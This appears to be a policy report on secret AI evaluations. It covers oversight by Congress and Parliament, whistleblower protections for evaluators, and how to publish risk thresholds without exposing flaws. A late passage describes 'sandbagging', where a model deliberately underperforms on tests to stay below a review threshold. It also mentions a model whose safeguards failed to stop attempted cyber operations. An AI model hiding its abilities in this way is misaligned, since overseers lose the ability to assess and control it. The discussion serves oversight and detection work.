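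The Pentagon's restriction of its weapons reports shows how secrecy can cut off warnings. Congress has used the reports to decide what to fund, and outside groups have used them to warn of weapons that don't work. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, which opposes the Golden Dome missile defence project on cost and other grounds, told Military Times that without the reports Congress has "a lot less information to work with". Members who can get the reports in other ways still lose outside groups' help in finding the important parts.

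Overseers still receive some complaints about secret AI work, but these don't represent the full range of officials' mistakes. An AI company knows how officials treated its own model and will complain if they were too strict. It has little reason to complain if they were too lenient, and the people a lenient decision puts at risk may not know about it.

### How patrols have worked

#### The estimate that few members read

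Before the Senate voted on the war in October 2002, every senator could read the classified estimate on Iraq's weapons in a guarded room. The Washington Post reported in 2004, citing congressional aides responsible for guarding the document, that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read past its five-page summary. When The Hill asked senators in 2007, 22 said they had read it. Members had an obvious motive to remember reading it, so the aides' count is probably more accurate, though a few members may have seen other copies.

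On either figure, more than three-quarters of the Senate voted without reading the full estimate. They had other ways to learn about it, including closed briefings, and reading it would not have changed every vote. But Senator Bob Graham, who chaired the Intelligence Committee and had read it, said its dissents and caveats made him doubt the case for war, and he voted no. Legislators may not use a document that is available to them, especially if they have to read it in a separate room without their usual staff.

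Legislators may also never receive the classified information meant for them. In 2011 the Obama administration prepared a classified paper explaining the bulk collection of phone records, so that all members of Congress could read it before voting to renew the law behind the programme. The House Intelligence Committee did not pass the paper on to the rest of the House.

#### The study of CIA interrogation

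The Senate Intelligence Committee's study of how the CIA detained and interrogated terrorism suspects is probably the most thorough examination of a secret programme in recent decades. It began after The New York Times reported in December 2007 that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. Committee staff started reading the cables that described the interrogations, and in March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to review the whole programme. Its staff went through more than six million pages of records and wrote a report of about 6,700 pages.

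Senate Intelligence Committee staff found from CIA records that the agency had treated prisoners far more brutally than it had told Congress and the public. They also checked 20 cases that the CIA had cited as proof that its methods worked, and found each claim wrong in some fundamental respect. Officials had briefed the committee's leaders on the programme from 2002, but those briefings had not revealed what the records contained. Most members first heard about the programme in 2006, hours before President Bush described it on television.

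The study was slow and expensive, and the public saw none of it until December 2014, when the committee published a summary of about 500 pages with roughly 7% blacked out. The CIA said it had spent about $40 million on the review, much of it on a secure site and contractors. Democrats on the committee blamed this expense on conditions the agency itself had set. CIA employees also searched computers that the committee's staff were using, and the agency's director apologised.

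The study also lost its bipartisan support when Republicans withdrew their staff in 2009. They later objected that the investigators had interviewed no CIA officers, which was a serious gap even though a criminal investigation had made such interviews difficult. The CIA accepted some criticisms but denied that it had systematically misled anyone.

In 2015 the Senate voted 78 to 21 to limit all government interrogators to the methods in the army's manual, and the limit became law. The Senate Intelligence Committee's full report on CIA interrogation is still secret. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the report belonged to Congress, so people could not get agencies' copies through the Freedom of Information Act. Closed oversight can therefore produce the best account of a secret programme while making that account harder for the public to obtain.

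### What Congress asked about AI in 2026

House members wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 18 June, six days after his department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They called the action a significant new use of export controls (Representative Liccardo's office, 2026). They acted quickly because Anthropic, a company with a grievance, had publicly raised the alarm.

On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain how it decides to limit access to advanced AI models. They requested "an unclassified response, with a classified annex if necessary" within 30 days (Senator Schiff's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). The request was well designed, because a fully classified answer would have been useless to the public and demanding a fully public one would have given officials an easy reason to refuse.

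Mark Warner was one of the five senators (Senator Warner's office, 2026). As vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, he could already ask for classified answers, so the letter was useful to him as a way to get an answer he could discuss openly. The senators' main argument was economic. MeriTalk quotes them as warning that customers might turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" process could suddenly cut off American ones. They also wanted Congress to write the framework into law.

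Republicans asked questions too, though not always about openness. *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, describes his 5 August letter urging the Treasury to consider ways for the government to see more of companies' unreleased models. That would inform officials, but not necessarily the public.

#### The questions about CAISI

Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House's select committee on China, asked the most direct questions about CAISI's silence. On 13 August Khanna (2026) asked Lutnick to justify, by 1 September, the removal of two CAISI directors, the deletion of a page about the unit's testing agreements and the block on its reports. He also asked why CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in its latest evaluations of Chinese models. Trump's own AI plan had called for the unit to publish such findings "as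 appropriate", which leaves officials a lot of discretion.

CAISI's halt appears not to have been complete. Khanna's letter cites a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, that CAISI carried out with UK AISI and that CAISI's parent institute posted online in July. The testers found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Officials may have made an exception for bad news about a foreign rival, or the British partner may have wanted to publish. One exception cannot settle which explanation is right, but it makes it less likely that the halt applied regardless of the result.

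*Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators asked in October about the industry's influence on the unpublished framework.

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged intelligence director Clayton and White House science director Kratsios to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. The Senate Commerce Committee (2026) posted what appears to be their letter, dated 17 November, which called on Clayton's task force to organise a national defence against AI-enabled attacks. It gave four examples of the danger, including flaws that AI had found in PHP, software used by millions of websites. All four were already public, and the estimate of how many sites the flaws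 might affect came from CNN. The senators may have known more and left it out because the letter was public, but readers learned nothing from it about the government's own assessment.

#### The replies

No reply to the August or October letters appears to be public. The administration may have answered privately, but the Commerce Department's record makes this doubtful. Zoe Lofgren, the top Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained on 16 October that the department had not produced a single document or formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. She set a new deadline of 6 November, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). Her announcement did not mention CAISI, so it is evidence only of how the department treats questions in general.

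Officials could ignore most of these letters because the senders were in the minority. Justice Department lawyers advised in 2017 that individual members of Congress, including a committee's top minority member, have no authority to demand information on its behalf. A letter can still put a question on record and show journalists what to ask.

### What may change in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control on 3 January 2027. NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026) explains that they will then be able to subpoena records and compel testimony. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts hearings and document requests about model testing from early in the year. Cantwell, who wants independent audits of models before release, is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, and Lofgren the House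 Science Committee.

Congressional investigations may not produce answers about sealed AI analysis soon. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) keep a running list of the investigations that lawmakers say they will pursue in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. The newest entries in late November were about the AI chip maker Nvidia, whose board had just reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive after input from senior government officials. Members of both parties demanded explanations within a day. The reinstatement was public and easy to understand, so anyone could raise concerns about it. CAISI's silence had lasted more than five months and drawn far less attention, although Nvidia's size and the suspicion of corruption also help explain the difference.

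In FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*, Lofgren said that AI was one of her legislative priorities and that she wanted language "more prescriptive on how money is spent". The interview's examples of planned oversight were mostly about cuts and reorganisations at science agencies. She could use similar spending language to make some of CAISI's funding depend on regular public reports.

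The committee would learn most by asking for specific documents, including any written instruction to stop publishing and CAISI's evaluation of Anthropic's new model. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the government took it offline, but that the results had little influence on the decision. With the evaluation, members could compare what testers found with what officials did.

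Congress could also set up ways to learn of AI safety incidents without relying on outsiders. Senior House Democrats have asked five leading AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review article, but the companies can decline. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) mentions a bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it receives a report of a serious incident. Members would then learn of an incident even if neither the company nor the department wanted to publicise it. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto this one.

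### Britain's committees

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both houses, whom the prime minister nominates and Parliament appoints. It oversees MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. It can also examine other intelligence work listed in a memorandum with the prime minister. The 2013 memorandum covers parts of the Cabinet Office, the Ministry of Defence and the Home Office, but not the technology department, which runs UK AISI.

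The committee can therefore look at the NCSC's work on AI, because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, but it may have no right to see what UK AISI does on its own. Transformer reports that UK AISI partners with the NCSC and has an interim director who used to be GCHQ's chief AI officer. These ties strengthen the case for extending the committee's remit but don't extend it. The committee has complained for years that ministers put security work in departments it doesn't oversee. The prime minister could fix this by agreeing a new memorandum.

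The prime minister also controls what the committee publishes and when. The committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference in October 2019. The public got it in July 2020, too late for voters to read before the December 2019 general election.

The Commons' Science, Innovation and Technology Committee can question ministers and officials about UK AISI, mostly in public, though it can also take evidence in private. It can't force a minister to attend. Like the Environmental Audit Committee with the longer ecosystem assessment, it can read a secret document only if the government agrees. A secret AI test could therefore go unexamined by either this committee or the one that may read secrets, because the latter may not oversee UK AISI.

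### When closed oversight works

Officials have a good argument for keeping oversight private. They can be frank with people who will protect a secret, and legislators can ask basic questions or change their minds without worrying about how it looks on television. Legislators can also press an agency to fix a weakness before an enemy learns of it. The public may never learn of these successes, so the known record probably makes closed oversight look worse than it is. But secrecy would also hide legislators who did nothing, so we can't conclude from this argument that closed oversight usually works.

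Legislative oversight has the best record when staff read the underlying documents. The Senate committee that compared the Iraq estimate with the white paper worked largely in private. Its members unanimously approved the 2004 report, which is the source of most of what outsiders know about how the two texts differ. The same committee's later inquiry into Russian interference in the 2016 election had support from both parties, interviewed more than 200 witnesses and led to five published volumes. The interrogation study was equally thorough, but people who distrust it can point to its lack of Republican support.

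Legislators also need expert help. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Cheney about a secret NSA surveillance programme. He said he felt unable to evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it, because he was not a technician and could not consult staff or lawyers. Most legislators would have the same difficulty evaluating an AI test on their own.

The successful inquiries ended with a long public account, which let outsiders check at least some of the reasoning. They also examined events that were mostly over. Closed oversight has a weaker record of correcting a decision in time, as the vote on Iraq showed. With a new AI model, officials may have only 30 days before the company gives it to trusted partners.

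Someone who hears that Congress is overseeing a secret AI programme can ask the committee's office whether its staff have read the test reports or only attended a briefing, whether any of them can judge the testing methods, and whether the committee plans to publish anything. Staff can answer these questions without revealing secrets.

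## Reporting a sealed finding from inside government or an AI company

Committees usually ask for a test report only after someone tells them it matters. The evaluators, analysts and engineers who have read the report are best placed to tell them, but the law limits whom they can talk to without risking their jobs or prison.

Suppose that after the imaginary water-utility test of March 2027, officials announce that the model showed "limited ability" to attack infrastructure. In fact, it took control of the pumps in 9 of 20 runs. As before, the software flaw is classified, and a confidentiality agreement covers the unclassified score. Four people know the real result: the CAISI evaluator who ran the test, an analyst at the National Intelligence Council who cited the result in a secret assessment, a company engineer with a security clearance who helped set up the test, and a UK AISI researcher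 who repeated it.

| Person | Whom they can tell | Is an understated danger enough? | Main risks of going to the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI evaluator | The inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel and, for most unclassified facts, Congress | Probably, if it is substantial and specific | Dismissal; prosecution if she reveals the flaw |
| Intelligence analyst | Superiors, an inspector general and, by a set procedure, the intelligence committees | Perhaps, but it may not count as an "urgent concern" | Prosecution and loss of clearance |
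| Company engineer | Managers, federal authorities and California's attorney general | Only if the company's own conduct is part of the problem | Dismissal and a lawsuit; prosecution if he reveals the flaw |
| UK AISI researcher | Managers and the Civil Service Commission | Yes, if it endangers anyone's health or safety | Dismissal; prosecution for anything the Official Secrets Act covers |

All four should see a lawyer first. They cannot describe the flaw even to the lawyer unless the government has cleared the lawyer to hear it.

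### The CAISSI evaluator

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most civilian federal staff. It protects an employee who reveals what she reasonably believes is a violation of law, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The evaluator therefore does not have to show that anyone broke a law, and she is protected even if her belief turns out to be wrong, as long as it was reasonable.

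To decide whether a danger is substantial and specific, judges consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. The evaluator can point to a real flaw, a planned release date and the risk to a town's water supply. Her agency could reply that the test was a simulation and that the company will add safeguards before release. Her case would be weaker if her only complaint were that officials should have asked for a longer delay, because the Act generally does not protect disagreement with a lawful policy decision.

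A 2012 amendment fits her complaint more closely. It protects staff who report censorship of research, analysis or technical information, and it defines censorship to include distorting or misrepresenting such material. The censorship must still break a law or cause one of the other harms listed in the original Act, so a misleading announcement about a harmless model would not count.

She can take the complaint, including the classified part, to the Commerce Department's inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that handles federal whistleblower cases. If the Special Counsel finds a substantial likelihood that she is right, the agency head must investigate and report back. The report goes to the president and Congress, and the Special Counsel normally publishes it unless it is classified. No other American channel open to these four people is designed to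 produce a public document.

She can also tell Congress about unclassified dangers. The Act protects her if she gives Congress classified information, but only if an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it reveals no intelligence sources or methods. The NSA classified the pump flaw, so that provision would not help her.

The Act can also protect a disclosure to a reporter, unless a statute specifically forbids it or an executive order requires secrecy for defence or foreign affairs. The second exception covers properly classified information, including the flaw. It is less clear whether the evaluator would be protected if she disclosed the score. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to cut protection on overnight flights. He kept his protection because only a regulation had forbidden the disclosure, so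 a "controlled unclassified" label based on a regulation should not remove the evaluator's protection by itself. But the Trade Secrets Act is a statute, and it makes it a crime for federal staff to reveal companies' secrets without authorisation. If "9 of 20" counts as a trade secret, she could lose her protection and face charges.

If her managers punish her, she can complain to the Special Counsel and then to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals. Normally she only has to show that her disclosure contributed to the punishment, and the agency must then prove that it would have taken the same action anyway. But some rulings have required stronger proof of retaliation from staff who report problems as part of their normal duties, according to a Senate announcement carried by Capitol Releases. An evaluator's job is to report what models can do, so her agency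 might argue that the stricter test applies. Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, have proposed a bill to restore the normal test.

Even a successful case can take years. The government fired Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, in 2004 after she told The Washington Post that she had too few officers to keep people safe. She won her job back in 2011.

### The intelligence analyst

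The Whistleblower Protection Act excludes the intelligence agencies. Their staff use the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 and related laws, which set out how to get a complaint to Congress:

1. The analyst reports an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, in his case the one for the whole intelligence community.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible.
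3. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees.
4. If it does not, the analyst can still go to the committees, but he must first notify the director and get instructions, through the inspector general, on how to do so securely.

A credible complaint should therefore reach Congress within 21 days. The fourth step has no comparable deadline for the director's instructions.

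An urgent concern can be a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity. The term also covers making a false statement to Congress about an important fact concerning such an activity, wilfully withholding such a fact from Congress, and retaliating against someone for reporting any of these. The law excludes differences of opinion about public policy.

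An understated AI risk does not fit this definition neatly. CAISI's test of a commercial model may not be an intelligence activity at all, though the NSA's classified benchmark is more likely to be one. Officials would probably also argue that how to describe a risk to the public is a policy choice. The analyst's best argument may be about what officials told Congress. If they gave the intelligence committees the same reassuring phrase about an NSA test and deliberately left out the score, he could complain about the omission without proving how dangerous the model is.

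He could also go to the intelligence community's analytic ombudsman, who looks into complaints of political bias. In January 2021 the ombudsman, Barry Zulauf, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that politics had affected assessments of Russian and Chinese interference in American elections. Those complaints were about wording and emphasis, as this analyst's would be, and nobody had to show that a law had been broken.

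Federal law bars agencies from firing or demoting the analyst, or revoking his clearance, for using the approved channels. He can ask a panel of three inspectors general to review his case, but he generally cannot take it to court.

None of this protects him if he gives classified information to a reporter. The Espionage Act of 1917 carries up to ten years in prison for each offence, and courts have not accepted a defence that the public needed to know. In 2018 a judge sentenced Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, to five years and three months for sending a news site one classified report on Russian attempts to hack election systems.

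### The company engineer

The engineer faces the same criminal law if he reveals the flaw, but has fewer protections at work. Federal law protects contractors' employees who tell Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials about dangers related to a federal contract. A company that volunteers a model for testing may have no such contract covering the test. The law also makes exceptions for intelligence work. Newsroom America reported that a bill to widen these protections was on the House's schedule for 30 November.

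#### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against certain employees who report a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager able to deal with it. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it might not cover an engineer who only prepared the model for testers.

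The danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a risk that a model will materially contribute, in specified ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An attack on one town's pumps might not meet that threshold, but an attack on every utility that uses the same controller might.

The law covers the company's conduct, so the engineer cannot use it just to complain that officials misled the public. He could report that the company plans to release the model without fixing the problem. He might also have a case if the company repeats the officials' reassurance, because SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must give staff an anonymous way to report such concerns internally.

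Congress may replace parts of California's SB 53. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on catastrophic AI risk, would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. In November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was reworking it to override only weaker state laws, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). An engineer who plans to rely on SB 53 in March 2027 should check that it still applies.

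#### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. He tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends on 3 January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

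The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover current and former employees and contractors who report "AI violations" or security lapses that might let someone steal a leading AI system. AI violations include breaches of federal law and any failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill does not specify whose failure it must be, so the engineer could argue that officials who played down the test result had failed to respond appropriately, an argument SB 53 would not allow.

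The bill would protect him if he told managers, regulators, law enforcement or any member of Congress, but not if he told reporters. It protects only lawful acts, so he still could not reveal the flaw to someone without a clearance. If the company fired him, he would complain to the Labor Department, and he could sue if it had not issued a final decision within 180 days. The remedies include getting his old job back and twice his lost pay, and the company could not use a contract to make him give up these rights.

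The ban on such contracts matters because AI companies' agreements have already discouraged people from speaking. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that OpenAI backed down after press coverage and that the law had offered him little protection. Twenty-two groups have endorsed the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

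An engineer can also warn the public without revealing a secret. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote a post accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the post spread widely. But a general warning gives outsiders nothing they can check against an official statement.

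#### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Workers can report inside the company or go directly to the authorities, and the AI Office has an online channel that accepts anonymous reports. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, so a company that ignored the water-utility result might be in breach even if nobody was hurt.

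The directive protects some disclosures to the press, which the American bill does not. A worker can go public if she has reported to the authorities and they have not acted in time, or if she reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or obvious danger. The directive does not protect her if she reveals classified information, because it does not change national rules on official secrets. It would also help an employee in an AI company's Dublin office more than an engineer employed in California.

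### The UK AISI researcher

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects most British workers, including civil servants, but not the staff of MI5, MI6 or GCHQ. A UK AISI researcher could have protection that an NCSC colleague working on the same test would lack, because the NCSC is part of GCHQ.

A whistleblower must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger, including a danger to anyone's health or safety and the deliberate concealment of such a danger. An understated test result could fit both. If she reports it to her employer, she has little more to prove. Telling a reporter is much riskier, because she must also show that doing so was reasonable overall, and usually that she had already raised the matter or had good reason to fear reprisals or a cover-up.

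She could also complain without having to prove danger. The Civil Service Code forbids officials from deceiving or knowingly misleading ministers, Parliament or others. If her managers told her to help write the misleading announcement, she could raise this within the department and then with the independent Civil Service Commission.

The 1998 Act does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime. The researcher is not intelligence staff, so under the Official Secrets Act 1989 prosecutors would have to show that her disclosure was damaging. The pump flaw might qualify as information that could help someone commit a crime. Anything the Americans shared in confidence could fall under international relations, and a court can treat its confidentiality as enough to show likely damage. The maximum sentence is two years.

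The researcher could not defend herself by arguing that the public needed to know. In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered the case of David Shayler, a former MI5 officer who had given documents to a newspaper. The judges ruled that the Act contained no public-interest defence and that the lack of one did not breach his right to free expression. They reasoned that he could have taken his concerns to senior officials or ministers, asked for permission to publish, and challenged a refusal in court. A jury later convicted him, and he received a six-month sentence.

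This reasoning holds only if the channels it relies on work well. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended a public-interest defence and an independent commissioner to investigate complaints. Parliament replaced the older official secrets laws in 2023 but left the 1989 Act in force without adding the defence.

### How the channels worked in three cases

#### The Ukraine complaint

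On 12 August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival, Joe Biden. Fourteen days later the inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and an urgent concern. The acting intelligence director, Joseph Maguire, then had seven days to send it to Congress. He instead asked the Justice Department, whose lawyers said that a president's phone call was not an intelligence activity and that the director did not have to forward the complaint.

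On 9 September Atkinson told the intelligence committees that the complaint existed, without revealing its contents. The committees received it on 25 September, 44 days after it was filed. The officer had not heard the call and relied partly on what colleagues had said, but the White House's record of the call supported the central claim. The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020. Trump fired Atkinson two months later.

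The complaint reached Congress because Atkinson disclosed that it existed and members publicly pressed for it. An analyst with a complaint about AI could face the same legal objection, since a Commerce Department announcement is even less obviously an intelligence activity than the president's call was.

#### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

A second complaint took nearly six times as long. On 21 May 2025 an intelligence employee alleged that officials had limited the distribution of a highly classified report for political reasons, and that an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed to refer a possible crime to the Justice Department. The first allegation concerned Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, whose office called the complaint baseless.

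CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* describes what happened next, drawing largely on a letter from the inspector general, Christopher Fox. His predecessor, Tamara Johnson, found that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but could not tell whether they were credible. Three days later she rejected the first allegation as not credible, but she remained unable to judge the second. Even so, the employee could still go to Congress, but needed security instructions from Gabbard, who gave them on 30 January 2026. Fox delivered the complaint on 2 February, after 257 days.

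Fox blamed the delay on the complexity of the classified material, staff who lacked the right clearances, changes of leadership and a 43-day government shutdown. These problems were real, but the shutdown covered only a sixth of the delay and began more than four months after the complaint. Gabbard said in December that nobody had told her she needed to give her approval. Her top lawyer then said the White House still had to review the guidance for a possible claim of executive privilege, and almost two more months passed.

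The delay was long, but not clearly illegal. The seven-day deadline applies when an inspector general finds a complaint credible, and Johnson had not. No public proof shows that Gabbard delayed the complaint to protect herself. But the procedure is weak because it let the director control when Congress could read a complaint about her own conduct.

The two inspectors general also disagreed about whether the complaint was urgent. Fox, a former aide to Gabbard, wrote that he would probably not have found it urgent. The Associated Press's *Complaint accuses Gabbard of playing politics with intelligence, which spy agency rejects* (2026) reported that the complaint would then never have gone to Congress. The House Intelligence Committee's Republican chairman read the complaint and agreed that it was not credible. Outsiders cannot check his judgement, but a complaint can be wrong even if it was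 badly delayed.

#### Katharine Gun

In January 2003, Katharine Gun, a translator at GCHQ, read an email from an NSA official asking for British help in spying on United Nations diplomats. Their countries' votes could have decided whether the Security Council backed an invasion of Iraq. Gun bypassed official channels and gave a copy to a friend, and it reached *The Observer*, which published it on 2 March.

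The email was genuine, though some people called it a fake because someone at the newspaper had changed its American spellings to British ones. The disclosure caused diplomatic protests, but the invasion began 18 days later.

Gun confessed and lost her job, and prosecutors charged her under the Official Secrets Act that November. Her lawyers planned to argue that she had acted out of necessity to save lives, and they asked for the government's legal advice on the war. Prosecutors dropped the case in February 2004, saying they no longer had a realistic prospect of convicting her. She avoided prison, but the case set no precedent that the UK AISI researcher could rely on. Gun had told the public something important in time for it to matter, which neither complaint channel was designed to do.

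### Complaints, outcomes and the loss of watchdogs

Figures on what happens to people who file complaints are incomplete, and there appears to be no official count of complaints about AI findings. In 2018, The Daily Beast described a draft report by the intelligence community's inspector general, whose investigators had examined 190 complaints of reprisal at six agencies. The agencies had found in favor of the whistleblower in only one case, which took 742 days.

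The low rate is poor evidence that the other 189 people had not suffered reprisals, because each agency was largely judging itself. Even so, some of their complaints were probably unfounded.

Delay is a problem elsewhere in government too. In September 2026, GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* urged the Department of Homeland Security to resolve retaliation complaints on time. The Labor Department, which would handle cases under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, upholds only a small percentage of retaliation complaints under similar laws, though many more are settled.

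Removals since 2025 have weakened several offices that complainants depend on. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that Trump had dismissed nearly 20 inspectors general by June 2026, and that in 2025 his administration put a hold on funding for the council that coordinates their work. Websites that many inspectors general used to receive tips went offline in October 2025. Trump also fired the Special Counsel and a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board that year. The board then went about six months without enough members to decide appeals.

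Most inspector general offices still have someone in charge, and career staff still take complaints. The effect on people who decide not to complain is harder to measure. An evaluator knows that the inspector general must protect her identity in most circumstances, but also that the president can remove the inspector general. If her unit's work moves to the White House, she may not know who, if anyone, can investigate.

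### Should the channels be wider?

The best reason to restrict the reporting channels is that a complainant may see only part of the evidence. The evaluator knows the test score, but officials may know that the company has since fixed its safeguards or that utilities have replaced the controller. Cleared investigators can examine both sets of facts before anyone raises an alarm. If the evaluator goes to a newspaper and is wrong, officials may be unable to correct her without revealing more secret information.

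Wider disclosure could also make AI companies less willing to volunteer their models for testing, and allies less willing to share what they know. Once a flaw is published, it cannot be made secret again, even if the tester meant well.

These are good reasons to restrict classified details and press disclosures, but they do not justify making a complainant wait for permission from the official she is complaining about, or limiting protection to reports of lawbreaking. Sayidali and colleagues point out that ordinary whistleblower law did not help the 13 current and former AI company employees who signed a public appeal in 2024, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Most ways of understating a test result are also legal. An official can give a misleading impression with accurate sentences, as the Iraq white paper largely did.

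Congress could fix much of this without letting anyone publish a secret. It could classify knowingly misrepresenting a severe AI test result as an urgent concern, and give the intelligence director a short deadline to issue security instructions when a complaint involves the director. If the director missed the deadline, the inspector general could deliver the complaint directly to cleared committee staff. Companies would have little reason to object, since the same staff can already ask for the test report.

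Even with such changes, the public would depend on someone other than the evaluator to disclose the finding. A committee that confirmed the evaluator's complaint could make the officials correct their announcement, or it could keep the matter private. For the complaint to improve public understanding, Congress would also have to require an unclassified account of the outcome, as the Special Counsel's procedure normally does for other federal staff. For the water-utility test, that account could be one sentence stating the score and whether the model's safeguards were on.

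## Publishing AI findings while withholding what is dangerous

If the White House published one sentence giving a model's score and the state of its safeguards, that would be more than it has disclosed about any model reviewed under its framework. Officials can usually publish more without helping an attacker, including the rule they apply, the result, the doubts about it, the total number of reviews, and a date for reconsidering what they withheld. UK AISI already does much of this, and GAO, Congress's auditor, tried a version of it in November 2026.

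### The rule and the threshold

Officials should publish the rule before they test anything, because people who announce a rule afterwards may have written it to fit the result.

Export controls are the main precedent. For decades, American officials have published the technical limits at which a product needs a licence, such as the key length of an encryption program or the performance of a chip, while keeping their methods of assessing the danger classified. De Mooy wants the same arrangement for AI. Public screening criteria would let developers predict whether they face a review, while the tests themselves would stay secret.

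The easiest screening criterion to publish is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The previous US federal threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's is 10²⁵. Developers know in advance how much compute they will use, but the amount is only a rough guide to danger because training methods keep getting more efficient and developers can add abilities after the main training run with little extra compute.

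Officials could instead describe the ability that worries them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) does this for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released on 3 September. To meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, a properly equipped model must be able to find new flaws in "many well-protected systems" and work out how to exploit them without human direction. That description contains no details attackers could use, but it gives the company much room to decide what counts as "many" and "well-protected".

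The drawback of a public rule is that it leaves officials less discretion. They may have to restrict a model they would rather leave alone, or explain why they didn't. The rule is useless if its wording is so loose that any decision fits it. A reader can check this by applying the rule to a model whose treatment she already knows, such as Fable 5. If she can't tell whether the rule would have covered it, the wording is too vague.

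#### Would developers stop just below the line?

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded two limits, one on computing performance and one on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which computed as fast as its restricted A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, under the limit of 600. A year later officials dropped the data-speed limit, which brought the A800 under the controls. Publishing the limit allowed a year of sales that officials had wanted to prevent, but they could see what Nvidia had done and fix the rule.

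Limits are harder to apply to AI than to chips. A chip with a slower connection really is slower, but a model can score below a limit and still have the ability, either because its developer trained it to fail that test or because the model itself underperforms. Testers call this "sandbagging", and UK AISI has published a trial of ten ways to detect it.

Officials can make review harder to evade by publishing which ability triggers it and keeping the test secret. For example, they could announce that they will review any model that can take over industrial equipment without human help. A developer could then avoid review by building a model without this ability, which is fine. It could also try to hide the ability, but that is difficult when it has never seen the tests. Officials can make hiding riskier by reserving the right to review some models that fall just short of the threshold.

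Large developers may learn roughly what a secret threshold is. Executive Order 14409 lets agencies share assessments with them, and a company that submits several models can estimate the threshold from the results, which small developers and the public cannot do. The objection is therefore a good reason to withhold only the exact pass mark on a fixed test.

A company's willingness to report that a model has met a threshold also depends on what happens to the model afterward. OpenAI published its threshold and then announced that Astra had met it, but it could still release the model with stronger safeguards. A company that expected a ban would have more reason to keep its model just below the threshold, or to claim that it had.

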